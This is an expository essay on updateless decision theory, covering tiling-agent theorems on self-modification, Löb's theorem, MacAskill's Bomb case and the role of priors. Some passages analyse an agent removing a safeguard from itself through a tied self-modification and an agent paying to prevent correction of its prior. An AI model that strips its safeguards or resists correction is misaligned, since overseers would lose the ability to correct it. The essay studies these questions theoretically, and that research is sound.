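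In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The program chose a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy *α* read that probability and forecast one-boxing with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + 1 − *α*. The expected reward is then

$$V(p) = 10\,[(2\alpha - 1)p + 1 - \alpha] + (1 - p)$$

Its slope is 20*α* − 11, so the best policy is always to take one box if the accuracy is above 0.55 and two if it is below. At an accuracy of 0.75, one-boxing is worth $7.50 and two-boxing $3.50. With a predictor that guesses at random, they are worth $5 and $6. The threshold is the same as in counterfactual mugging because the prize there is also ten times the cost. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the program consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward.

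This is modest evidence for choosing by policy. The program knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Its worst-case reasoning also made no difference, because the rules were fully specified. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason. The experiment can't show that the reason is wrong, because both agents would make the same choice.

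The program's rule for updating is more relevant to whether an acting agent can agree with its earlier plan. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps their expected value as a constant and adds it to the value of what is still possible. If we apply this rule to counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads still counts the $50 that the policy of paying earns on average through tails. Paying is then worth −5 + 50, or $45, and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent can take the observation into account and still want to pay. Aryal and colleagues didn't test this case. In their Newcomb experiment, the program received no observation before choosing that could have made its updated preferences conflict with its plan.

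## Proofs that an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself

A UDT agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it seems to gain nothing by binding itself in advance or installing a different procedure. A proof of this must specify what a self-modification does, which modifications are available, and what the agent believes about its own later choices. Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof for UDT when they wrote *Understanding Trust*. They offer several theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

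### Agents that demand proof

The theorems continue research on what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called "tiling agents" in 2013. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later self, so the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. AI safety motivated this research, since a safeguard is of limited use if an AI system would remove it when given the chance.

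Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that reason by formal proof. Suppose an agent acts only if it has proved, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering handing control to a successor that follows the same rule using the same system. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument: the successor will do only what *T* proves safe, and whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. The agent has to prove the second premise in *T* itself.

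Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent of this kind from approving a successor, or its own later self, simply because they share its standard of proof. The theorem says that if a formal system *T* is strong enough for basic arithmetic and proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* also proves *P*. The agent can therefore show that a proof of an action's safety would be reliable only if it can already prove that action safe. If it could show that proofs were reliable for every statement, including "0 = 1", then *T* would prove that 0 = 1. The agent could approve a successor that relied on a weaker system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

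Some researchers still try to repair the proof-based approach. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) discusses a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, and then restores its self-trust with a tweak. Demski and colleagues instead start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect its later choices to be at least as good as any it could impose instead, rather than prove that they will be good. Armstrong didn't prove a tiling theorem from this observation.

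### What a self-modification does

In the model that Demski and colleagues use, the agent's memories are part of what it observes. Some actions are self-modifying, which means they force certain responses to certain other observations, whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Each self-modifying action has a look-alike that appears identical from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

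We can use look-alikes to remove a self-modification from a policy without changing how the agent behaves. Suppose policy *π* performs the self-modifying action *m* on observation *o*, and write *m̂* for the look-alike. The new policy is

$$\pi'(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{m} & \text{if } x = o \\ \text{the response that } m \text{ forces} & \text{if } m \text{ forces a response to } x \\ \pi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

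Repeating this until no self-modifications remain gives the effective policy, eff(*π*). An agent with this policy appears to act exactly as the self-modifying agent does, but without modifying itself. The model excludes problems in which the process never ends or its result depends on the order of the steps. It does not represent time explicitly, so each problem must be described in a way that lets an agent modify only its later acts.

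Counterfactual mugging illustrates this if we let the agent bind itself beforehand. In the morning, the agent can rewire itself to hand over $10 if asked, pretend to rewire itself, or do nothing. Later, an infallible predictor tosses a coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads.

| Morning | Response to the request | Effective policy | Value |
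|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Rewire | Refuse | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |
| Do nothing | Pay | Do nothing, then pay | $45 |
| Do nothing | Refuse | Do nothing, then refuse | $0 |

The second row describes an agent that would have refused if it had not rewired itself. The top three policies have the same effective policy and the same value. Demski and colleagues make this a general requirement, called Policy Fairness. If *V*(*π*) is the expected utility of having policy *π*, calculated from the prior, then

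$$\text{if } \text{eff}(\pi_1) = \text{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } V(\pi_1) = V(\pi_2)$$

A world that punished agents for walking east could satisfy this condition, since any agent can walk in another direction, but a world that punished agents for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair in Demski and colleagues' sense.

Research outside updateless theory relies on a similar assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that neither an agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on whether it has modified itself. According to the paper, this is reasonable if the environment can't interfere with the agent's internal workings. Under this assumption, the paper finds that a designer can prevent dangerous self-modifications without making the agent's utility function penalise them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational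 Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption in its worst-case analysis of agents with limited rationality.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies. Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes a self-modification.

For any self-modifying policy *π*, the effective policy eff(*π*) contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy. *π* and eff(*π*) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same value. So for every policy that includes a self-modification, there is an equally good one that doesn't.

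In the example, the agent can get $45 by rewiring itself or by doing nothing in the morning and paying when asked. If picking up the soldering iron costs $1, rewiring is worth $44, and so is pretending to rewire and then paying when asked. Policy Fairness still holds, and the agent now strictly prefers to do nothing in the morning.

If the fee applied only to real rewiring, Policy Fairness would fail, because rewiring would be worth $44 while its look-alike followed by payment would be worth $45. The theorem's conclusion would still hold, because the proof needs only that a self-modifying policy is worth no more than its effective policy. A world that only penalises self-modification meets this condition.

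An updateless agent can have a reason to modify itself when the world rewards self-modification directly. Suppose the predictor can tell whether the agent has really rewired itself and pays the $100 only if it has. Rewiring is worth $45, but pretending to rewire and then paying is worth −$5, because the agent loses $10 on heads and gets nothing on tails. The two policies have the same effective policy but different values, so Policy Fairness fails. The best the agent can do without modifying itself is to refuse to pay and get nothing, so UDT 1.1 chooses to rewire. If the predictor instead rewarded any agent that *appeared* to rewire itself and would pay, pretending would work as well as rewiring, and Policy Fairness would hold again.

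An EDT agent would modify itself even in the original, fair version. It knows that it will refuse to pay once it has seen heads, so if it does nothing in the morning, it ends up in the bottom row of the table. UDT 1.1 can choose the row above because it will still be using its prior when it is asked to pay.

The proof holds for any prior, however inaccurate. An agent that was certain the coin would land heads would see no reason to pay or to bind itself to pay, even though not paying costs it $45 on average.

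Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a result that meets the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The principle requires a theory of trust to allow for cases where an agent can't predict another agent's actions and has to base its trust on general knowledge of how the other agent chooses. It also applies to an agent's trust in its later self, since an agent with limited computing power can't work out every future response in advance.

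### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it selects only its response to the current observation and may be uncertain how it would respond to other observations. But this uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself.

Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks in the morning that it will probably pay when asked. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to paying, and suppose *c* does not depend on what it does in the morning as long as it doesn't rewire itself. Doing nothing is then worth $45*c*, while rewiring is worth $45. If *c* is 0.9, doing nothing is worth $40.50, so the agent would pay up to $4.50 to rewire itself. It would not need to spend this money, because UDT 1.0 would in fact pay when asked.

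The button problem gives UDT 1.0 a different reason to modify itself. In the version that Demski and colleagues describe, one agent makes both presses. It knows which press it is making, but it forgets the first before making the second. As before, if it is 80% sure that its other press will be red, it values red at $4 and green at $2. If it can also press green and modify itself so that its second press must be green, it prefers to do that, because two green presses guarantee the $10 prize.

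Demski and colleagues exclude both situations with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let *S* be the agent's actual policy, and write *V*(*S*(*o*) = *a*) for the expected utility of responding to *o* with *a*. The assumption is that for every policy *π*,

$$\text{if } V(\pi) \ge V(S), \text{ then } V(S(o) = \pi(o)) \ge V(S(o) = S(o)) \text{ for every } o$$

On the right-hand side, *π*(*o*) and the final *S*(*o*) stand for the acts that those policies prescribe. In words, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each act in that policy to be at least as good as the act it would take itself. The button problem violates this condition because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but the agent thinks that pressing green first is worse than pressing red first.

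If both assumptions hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose that on some observation it strictly preferred a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. It would then take a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that it judges the effective policy's response to that observation to be at least as good as the self-modification. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

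The proof applies Policy Coordination only to the agent's own effective policy, and in that case the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. In the mugging example, an agent that rewires itself has the effective policy of pretending and then paying. Policy Coordination requires the agent to value pretending at no less than $45, so 45*c* must be at least 45, which means the agent must be certain that it will pay. Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem on this ground, calling the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The assumption doesn't show how the agent could come to trust itself by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

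### An agent that reasons about its own later choice

Their most developed theorem replaces these two assumptions with five more detailed ones. Suppose the agent observes *o* and considers a self-modifying action *m* that would force it to respond to a later observation *o′* with *f*.

**Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action forces the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another self-modification, which prevents chains of modifications.

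**Fine-Grained Fairness** requires the self-modifying action to be worth exactly as much as its look-alike would be if the agent were going to respond to *o′* with *f* anyway. For example, rewiring itself to pay must be worth the same to the agent as pretending to rewire itself and then choosing to pay.

**Faith in Joint Argmax** applies to an agent that doesn't know which combination of a response to *o* and a response to *o′* is best. If the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one from the best combination, it must still expect at least as much utility as it assigns to any specific combination.

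**Action Coordination** means that the agent is certain that the response to *o′* that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of responses. This condition fails in the button problem if the agent expects its other press to be red, because red then looks best on its own, but the best combination is green and green.

**Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will respond to each observation with whatever UDT 1.0 selects, but it doesn't have to know what the response will be.

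The conclusion is again that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. In the proof, *a* ranges over ordinary responses to *o*, and *a′* over responses to *o′*. *J* is the description "the response to *o′* that belongs to the best combination", and *K* is the description "the response to *o′* that UDT 1.0 selects".

$$\begin{aligned} V(S(o) = m) &= V(S(o) = \hat{m},\ S(o') = f) \\ &\le \max_{a,\,a'} V(S(o) = a,\ S(o') = a') \\ &\le \max_a V(S(o) = a,\ S(o') = J) \\ &= \max_a V(S(o) = a,\ S(o') = K) \\ &= \max_a V(S(o) = a) \end{aligned}$$

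The first line uses Fine-Grained Fairness to replace the self-modification with its look-alike. The second holds because no combination can be better than the best one. The third uses Faith in Joint Argmax to replace specific responses with the description *J*. Action Coordination lets us replace *J* with *K*. Finally, the agent already knows that it will do what UDT 1.0 selects, so supposing it adds nothing and we can drop *K*. The best ordinary act is therefore worth at least as much as the self-modification.

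In the mugging example, rewiring is worth $45, the same as pretending and then paying, and no combination of ordinary acts is worth more. The agent knows it will respond to the request with whatever UDT 1.0 selects, and it expects this to be worth at least $45. Doing nothing in the morning is therefore also worth at least $45, so the agent has no reason to rewire itself.

This argument fails for EDT at the step from *J* to *K*. In the morning, an EDT agent judges that the best combination includes paying, but it will refuse when the request arrives. The proof works for UDT because a UDT agent uses the same prior for both choices.

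Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the theorem in an appendix. It reaches a stronger conclusion, that a self-modification is no better than its own look-alike, but requires that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button problem always violates this condition, because an agent that learned it would press red at one point would want to press red at the other. The later version can cover the button problem if the agent gives green a probability of more than 1/3 for one press, because green then looks best for the other press and is also part of the best combination.

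### How well the agent must know itself

The five-assumption theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle in one respect, because the agent can trust its later choice without knowing what it will be. But under Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent must either know how good that choice will be or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues say this assumption "is almost a violation of the Vingean Principle" and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

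An agent can fail to meet the assumption even if it knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects. Suppose the earlier agent, which was 90% sure it would pay, knows this but hasn't finished working out what UDT 1.0 selects. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer being "pay", so it values its later choice at $40.50. The best combination it can specify is worth $45. Because the agent values its later choice at $4.50 less than that, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent has a reason to bind itself.

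*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed manuscript, points out that such a shortfall has a limited effect. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and all the later steps are equalities, so an agent that undervalues its future choice by at most *ε* will prefer a self-modification by at most *ε*. We can check this by adding *ε* to the right-hand side of the chain of inequalities above, from the third line onwards. In the example, the agent will pay no more than $4.50 to bind itself.

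The manuscript also claims that *ε* shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns from experience, but this claim is less secure. In the argument, the agent learns the value of pretending to modify itself and then performing the forced act, which it can try repeatedly. The agent also needs an accurate estimate of the value of really modifying itself, which it may never try. Fine-Grained Fairness makes the true values equal, but the manuscript doesn't show that the agent's estimates will become equal. Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain in any realistic theorem about learning agents. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

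The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. For example, it must have an expectation about what will happen if it performs the act with the highest expectation. Paul Christiano and colleagues have proposed a framework that permits such reasoning without contradiction, but nobody could compute the results in practice. These difficulties arise for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with the one in traditional models of rational action, which is cleanly separated from its environment.

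Knowledge of Decision Procedure is also demanding, because it rules out malfunctions. Suppose an agent gives a 1% probability to a fault that would make it refuse the predictor's request, and the predictor would take the fault into account. Doing nothing is then worth $44.55. The model assumes that self-modifications never fail, so the agent will pay up to 45 cents to rewire itself. Paying seems reasonable only because of this assumption. If rewiring had a 2% chance of causing the same fault, it would be worth $44.10, and the agent would be better off doing nothing.

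Demski changed how the model treats self-modification in a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025). According to his *Understanding Trust project update* from January 2026, the earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were known with certainty. In the later paper, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

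### Ties and unknown successors

All of these theorems establish only weak self-ratification, which doesn't rule out modifications that tie with doing nothing. In the table for the mugging example, rewiring and then paying is worth $45, as is doing nothing and then paying, so an agent that breaks ties at random may rewire itself. This would do no harm by the agent's own standard, but it could matter to a designer. If the prior gives some observation a probability of zero, responses to it don't affect expected utility, so UDT 1.1 would be indifferent to a modification that removed a safeguard meant for that situation.

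A tie-breaking rule that favours leaving oneself unchanged would solve this problem. A small penalty for self-modification would also solve it, as in the example with the $1 fee, but the theorems don't guarantee that every modification will carry a penalty.

The model also restricts what the agent can turn itself into, because a self-modification forces specific responses that the agent can identify in advance. Demski and colleagues say they have in mind agents that edit their own source code, but they let agents modify responses directly because this is simpler. The simplification matters when an agent might install a procedure without knowing what that procedure will do.

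An earlier essay, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, describes an agent that would like to hand control to another program even though its environment is fair, meaning that nothing rewards or punishes the agent's way of thinking. The environment rewards the agent for performing a certain dance. The agent isn't sure that it remembers the steps, and the other program would certainly perform them correctly. If the agent could find out what the program's next move would be, it could copy the move and keep its own procedure. The essay therefore assumes that an agent can always work out what an alternative program would do and copy it.

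That essay studies an agent that chooses both an action and a successor program at every step. The agent gets its probabilities from something like a logical inductor, which uses a simulated market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. The essay argues that, under four assumptions, an agent that starts out maximising expected utility will always choose successors that do the same. The assumptions include the ability to copy, a form of fairness, and a form of trust in the agent's own future beliefs.

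The remaining assumption, which resembles Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the specific action the agent takes. CDT can violate this in Matching Pennies against a predictor who always wins. If a causal agent thinks it is equally likely to show heads or tails, it gives each a value of 0.5, but it has also learned to expect 0 from playing. An evidential agent expects 0 from heads, from tails, and from playing, so its estimates agree.

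The essay presents its proof as preliminary. The proof relies on exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies the relevant ones only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random, because its later self won't always choose what looks best. But without exploration, the agent may have no sensible estimates for acts it never performs. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to avoid this conflict by having the agent explore less and less often. The agent in the earlier essay also uses evidential decision theory rather than UDT, and the author doesn't know what it would do in Parfit's hitchhiker.

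Demski has also worked on trust between agents that do update. In *Abram Demski*, an undated mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, he says he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory so that he can model something closer to what happens in AI laboratories. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other. Another undated MATS profile describes his main line of work as still beginning with an agent that has to trust itself.

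### When a commitment is better evidence than the act

The fairness assumption may fail even if nobody rewards or punishes agents for how they think. UDT evaluates a choice partly by what it indicates about the rest of the world, and self-modification may indicate something different from what the later act it forces would indicate.

Suppose an agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma this evening against another program. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. This morning, each can bind itself to cooperate. The two programs reason identically in the morning, so they always make the same choice about binding. By evening their reasoning differs, and if they are unbound, their choices match only 60% of the time.

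| Agent's policy | What the other program does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bind itself to cooperate | Also binds itself | 2 |
| Pretend to bind itself, then cooperate | Pretends, then cooperates with probability 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing, then cooperate | Does nothing, then cooperates with probability 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing, then defect | Does nothing, then cooperates with probability 0.4 | 1.8 |

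A UDT agent strictly prefers to bind itself. Binding is worth 2, while pretending and then cooperating is worth 1.2, because binding is better evidence that the other program will cooperate. Policy Fairness therefore fails, even though the payoffs depend only on whether each program cooperates in the evening and neither program inspects the other's circuits.

The problem disappears if the other program is an exact copy whose evening choice also always matches. Cooperating by choice is then worth 2, the same as binding. But the theorems require the two kinds of evidence to match in every problem they cover, and this doesn't follow from the payoffs depending only on behaviour.

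*Probabilistic Tiling* makes a related point in reply to a commenter who thought fairness would follow if utility depended only on actions. The world might contain a predictor of the agent, so learning that the agent will choose an action could be bad news about what that action will achieve. The commenter then restated fairness as the assumption that utility is uncorrelated with certain facts about what certain policies output.

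Demski and colleagues defend the fairness assumption by arguing that every tiling theorem needs one like it, because otherwise the environment could punish tiling. This is a good reason to exclude a predictor who pays only agents that have rewired themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude the evening game, where the environment punishes nothing and the agent would still benefit from a commitment.

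Evaluating self-modifications only by their causal effects would exclude the correlation. An agent that binds itself doesn't cause the other program to do the same, so binding would lose its advantage over pretending and then cooperating. But UDT relies on similar correlations when it takes one box after the prediction has been made, and without them it would again have CDT's reasons to modify itself. If UDT keeps them, it can do without commitments only in problems where committing to an act and later choosing it are equally good evidence about everything else that affects the payoff.

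## The starting beliefs that an updateless procedure depends on

An updateless agent's policy is best according to its prior, and the theorem about UDT 1.1 holds for any prior, however poor. The agent usually knows more when it acts than it did at the start. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads loses $10 by following its prior. The philosopher Will MacAskill designed a case in which an agent dies because it follows its prior.

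### A bomb in the left box

The case, Bomb, comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The agent, who is the last person in the universe, faces two open boxes and must take one. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box the agent would take. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note telling the agent that she had predicted "right".

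Suppose the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and let *L* be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. An agent that sees no bomb will take the left box for free, so the policies differ only in how the agent responds to a bomb.

| Response to seeing a bomb | Probability of a bomb | Loss if there is a bomb | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | 1 in a trillion trillion | *L* | *L* ÷ 1 trillion trillion |
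| Take the right box | Almost 1 | $100 | Almost $100 |

According to the prior, taking the left box is better unless the loss *L* exceeds about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. UDT therefore recommends the left box for any smaller loss, and so does functional decision theory. CDT and EDT recommend the right box because the agent can see the bomb.

MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking the left box violates this principle. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, but he replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

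In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends the updateless choice, taking the left box, as optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. As in his design view, he judges agents by how they do across everything that might happen in the problem. Agents that would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and they save $100. On this view, criticising the choice because a rare agent burns is like criticising a bet at excellent odds because it lost.

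The comparison with a lost bet is incomplete, because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, while the person facing the bomb can still survive by paying $100. The predictor is dead, nobody will ever predict this person again, and the policy of taking the left box saves money only in cases that the person knows are not actual. The updateless theorist therefore can't name any benefit the person will get from taking the left box. The only reason to take it is that a good policy prescribes it, and someone who thinks that acts should be judged by present knowledge will not accept that as a reason.

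MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the prior at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, yet she should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that this confuses an act with a policy. If her prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favourite, always ordering avocado would get her the better sandwich 60% of the time, while ordering whichever she turned out to prefer would get it every time. UDT recommends the second policy, so she orders hummus. Ordering hummus when she prefers it has no effect on the cases where she prefers avocado, whereas in Bomb the response to a bomb affects how often there is one.

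The verdict in Bomb also depends on what the simulated agent sees, which the story doesn't specify. One commenter points out that if the simulated agent sees an empty left box, UDT takes the right box on seeing a bomb. The prediction then depends only on how the agent responds to an empty box, so UDT gains nothing by being willing to take the left box and burn.

If the simulated agent sees a bomb, an agent looking at a bomb may be the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves, whichever of the two they are, should take the right box, because the left box kills them if they are real and the choice makes no difference to them if they are about to vanish. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to histories of the world, not to an agent's place within them. Another commenter answers that even a selfish person, before opening their eyes, would want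 to commit to the left box. The first commenter agrees but notes that the person has not made that commitment.

### A theory of commitment and a theory of action

That exchange suggests a compromise in which agents use UDT to decide what to commit to and CDT or EDT to judge which acts are rational. People can resolve now to do whatever they would have wanted to commit to, and if the resolution holds, they will take the left box. They needn't believe at the time that taking it is rational.

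MacAskill proposes a related view, global causal decision theory, which applies CDT to dispositions, rules and characters as well as acts. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He therefore thinks functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly.

The truce supports UDT less than it seems to. A CDT agent will approve only a resolution that excludes predictions already made, as Son-of-CDT does, and an EDT agent will approve only one that excludes whatever the agent has already observed. Under either theory, someone who first hears of UDT while looking at the bomb has no reason to resolve to take the left box. A commitment to act on the prior in every case, including those already under way, needs support that neither theory provides.

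MacAskill adds that the best disposition depends on who chooses it and what they know. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes and he didn't know their contents, he would want his child to follow EDT or functional decision theory. If he knew the contents and his child didn't, he would want her to follow CDT. An updateless theorist can agree, but must then explain why the agent's own prior is the right point of view when better-informed ones are available.

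Demski rejects the truce because it puts an agent's decisions in conflict, and the conflict can be severe, as in Bomb. Before the prediction, the agent would pay almost $100 for a device that forced it to take the left box. After seeing the bomb, it would give nearly everything it owned to disable the device. If both theories are correct about their own subjects, an agent that follows them may pay first to bind itself and then to free itself. Demski's argument will persuade only those who already think that a rational agent's decisions should fit together across the different observations it might make.

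### No verdict without a prior

CDT and EDT can advise an agent from its present beliefs, including, for CDT, its beliefs about causes. UDT also needs the agent's prior, which descriptions of decision problems often leave out. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the reader learns that the coin has landed heads and has to infer that the prior probability of heads was one half. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that reconstructing the prior is an important part of applying UDT and deserves study in its own right.

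If the prior probability of heads is *h*, the policy of paying the mugger is worth

$$-10h + 100(1 - h) = 100 - 110h$$

which is positive when *h* is below 10/11. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent's prior gives heads a probability of 0.95. Paying is then worth −$4.50 by its calculation, so it refuses, although paying would in fact bring in $45 on average.

This agent will not want to correct its prior. By its own estimate, a replacement prior that made it pay would cost it $4.50, so it would spend up to that amount to prevent the correction. The same holds for any prior *P* and any alternative *Q*. If *π*<sub>P</sub> is the best policy by *P* and *π*<sub>Q</sub> the best by *Q*, then

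$$V_P(\pi_P) \ge V_P(\pi_Q)$$

This inequality is true by definition for any prior *P*, because the best policy is chosen by its expected utility under *P*. Self-endorsement is therefore no evidence that a prior is good.

Demski points out that the argument applies only if the agent can write down the alternative beliefs in detail. Alice may want to defer to Bob's beliefs because she thinks he has seen more and his beliefs are more accurate than hers, even though she doesn't know what they are. She may also want to defer to her own later beliefs for the same reason, though she can't yet say what they will be.

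UDT has trouble with broad priors, which are a natural remedy for bad ones. A broad prior gives some probability to many different worlds so that the agent can learn which one it inhabits. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives probability 1/2 each to Earth and Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for policies that are updateful everywhere else. On Earth, the agent meets the counterfactual mugger. A policy of paying the mugger gains $45 on average if the agent is on Earth, but loses the lizards' reward if the agent is in Lizard World. If the reward is above $45, a UDT agent refuses to pay. If Lizard World had a probability of only one in a million, a reward of about $45 million would have the same effect.

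The agent may have lived on Earth for decades and seen no lizards, but this doesn't change the calculation. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says of this problem that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubts that the problem is peculiar to UDT, because any Bayesian might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples for life. The comparison is fair for hypotheses that no observation could refute. But an updateful agent can rule out Lizard World by looking around, while a UDT agent keeps making sacrifices for it after looking. UDT therefore needs a much better prior than rival theories do.

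### Evidence that the predictor also considers

A mediocre prior does less damage if the agent can respond to evidence, which UDT sometimes allows. Demski and colleagues show when it does, using a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. The agent's prior treats every possible bias as equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the predictor lets the agent watch several demonstration tosses. If the coin then lands heads, she asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, she decides whether to give the agent $100.

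In Version A, she asks what the agent would have done on heads *after the demonstration it actually saw*. The best policy is then to estimate the probability of heads from the demonstration, and pay if it is below 10/11. With this prior, an agent that has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 2}$$

After eight heads in a row, this is 9/10, so the agent should pay. After nine, it is 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten, it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse.

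In Version B, the predictor ignores which demonstration took place. On tails, she pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. UDT now pays whatever the demonstration shows, even after ten heads in ten tosses, a result with a prior probability of 1/11.

| Effect of paying after ten heads | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
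| Average cost on heads | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| Average gain on tails | $0.76 | $4.55 |
| Net effect | −$0.08 | +$3.71 |

The cost is the same in both versions. In Version A, the agent gains only if ten heads are followed by tails, which is unlikely. In Version B, its willingness to pay after ten heads also raises its chance of getting the $100 after every other demonstration. Paying after every demonstration is worth $45 in Version B, the same as in the original problem with a fair coin.

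UDT thus takes account of the demonstration exactly when the predictor does. This follows from the earlier result that updating makes no difference if an agent's response to one observation doesn't affect what happens after others. In Version A, a long enough demonstration will correct most mistakes in an agent's prior about the coin. It doesn't help in Version B, where the original probabilities still matter however much the agent sees.

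### Facts that an agent can only calculate

Agents also learn by calculating. Someone who knows the definition of pi may have no idea what its billionth binary digit is, although the definition settles it. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is *logical uncertainty*. (Demski and colleagues prefer "computational uncertainty".)

The predictor can replace the coin with this digit. If the digit is 0, she asks for $10. If it is 1, she gives $100 to an agent that she predicts would have paid if the digit had been 0. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit and gives each value a probability of 1/2 would value a policy of paying at $45, as before. The agent then calculates the digit, finds that it is 0, and is asked for the $10.

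UDT's recommendation depends on how much mathematics the prior already contains. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth. A prior that follows this rule assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that the digit is 0, so paying is worth −$10 and an agent using UDT refuses. If the prior is uncertain about the digit, the agent pays. The instruction not to update doesn't determine which of these priors the agent should use.

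The digit also differs from the coin because it could not have been 1, whereas the coin could have landed tails. MacAskill raises a similar difficulty against functional decision theory, which requires considering what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. When he tries to imagine a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, so nothing of value. If a different digit of pi would also require such a world, nobody would be there to receive the $100. Demski replies that other theories face related problems. For instance, EDT has trouble with an agent that is a computer program and can prove what it will do.

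An updateless agent might avoid describing impossible worlds by relying on the expectations it had before it did the calculation, but it must then decide how far back to go. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 if 17 × 24 is 408 and otherwise rewards those who would have paid. Before multiplying the numbers, the agent might have thought 408 was as likely to be wrong as right. UDT with that prior pays, although most people would think it foolish to give up money for the sake of a multiplication error. Using a later prior avoids this mistake but gives up some useful commitments, because the agent would already know the digits and sums that a predictor might use.

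The earliest beliefs are also arbitrary. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because the agent hasn't had time to make its beliefs consistent with each other. The agent might give 17 × 24 = 408 a probability of 0.03 for no reason. If such beliefs determined its policy forever, that policy would be close to a random guess.

### What logical induction supplies

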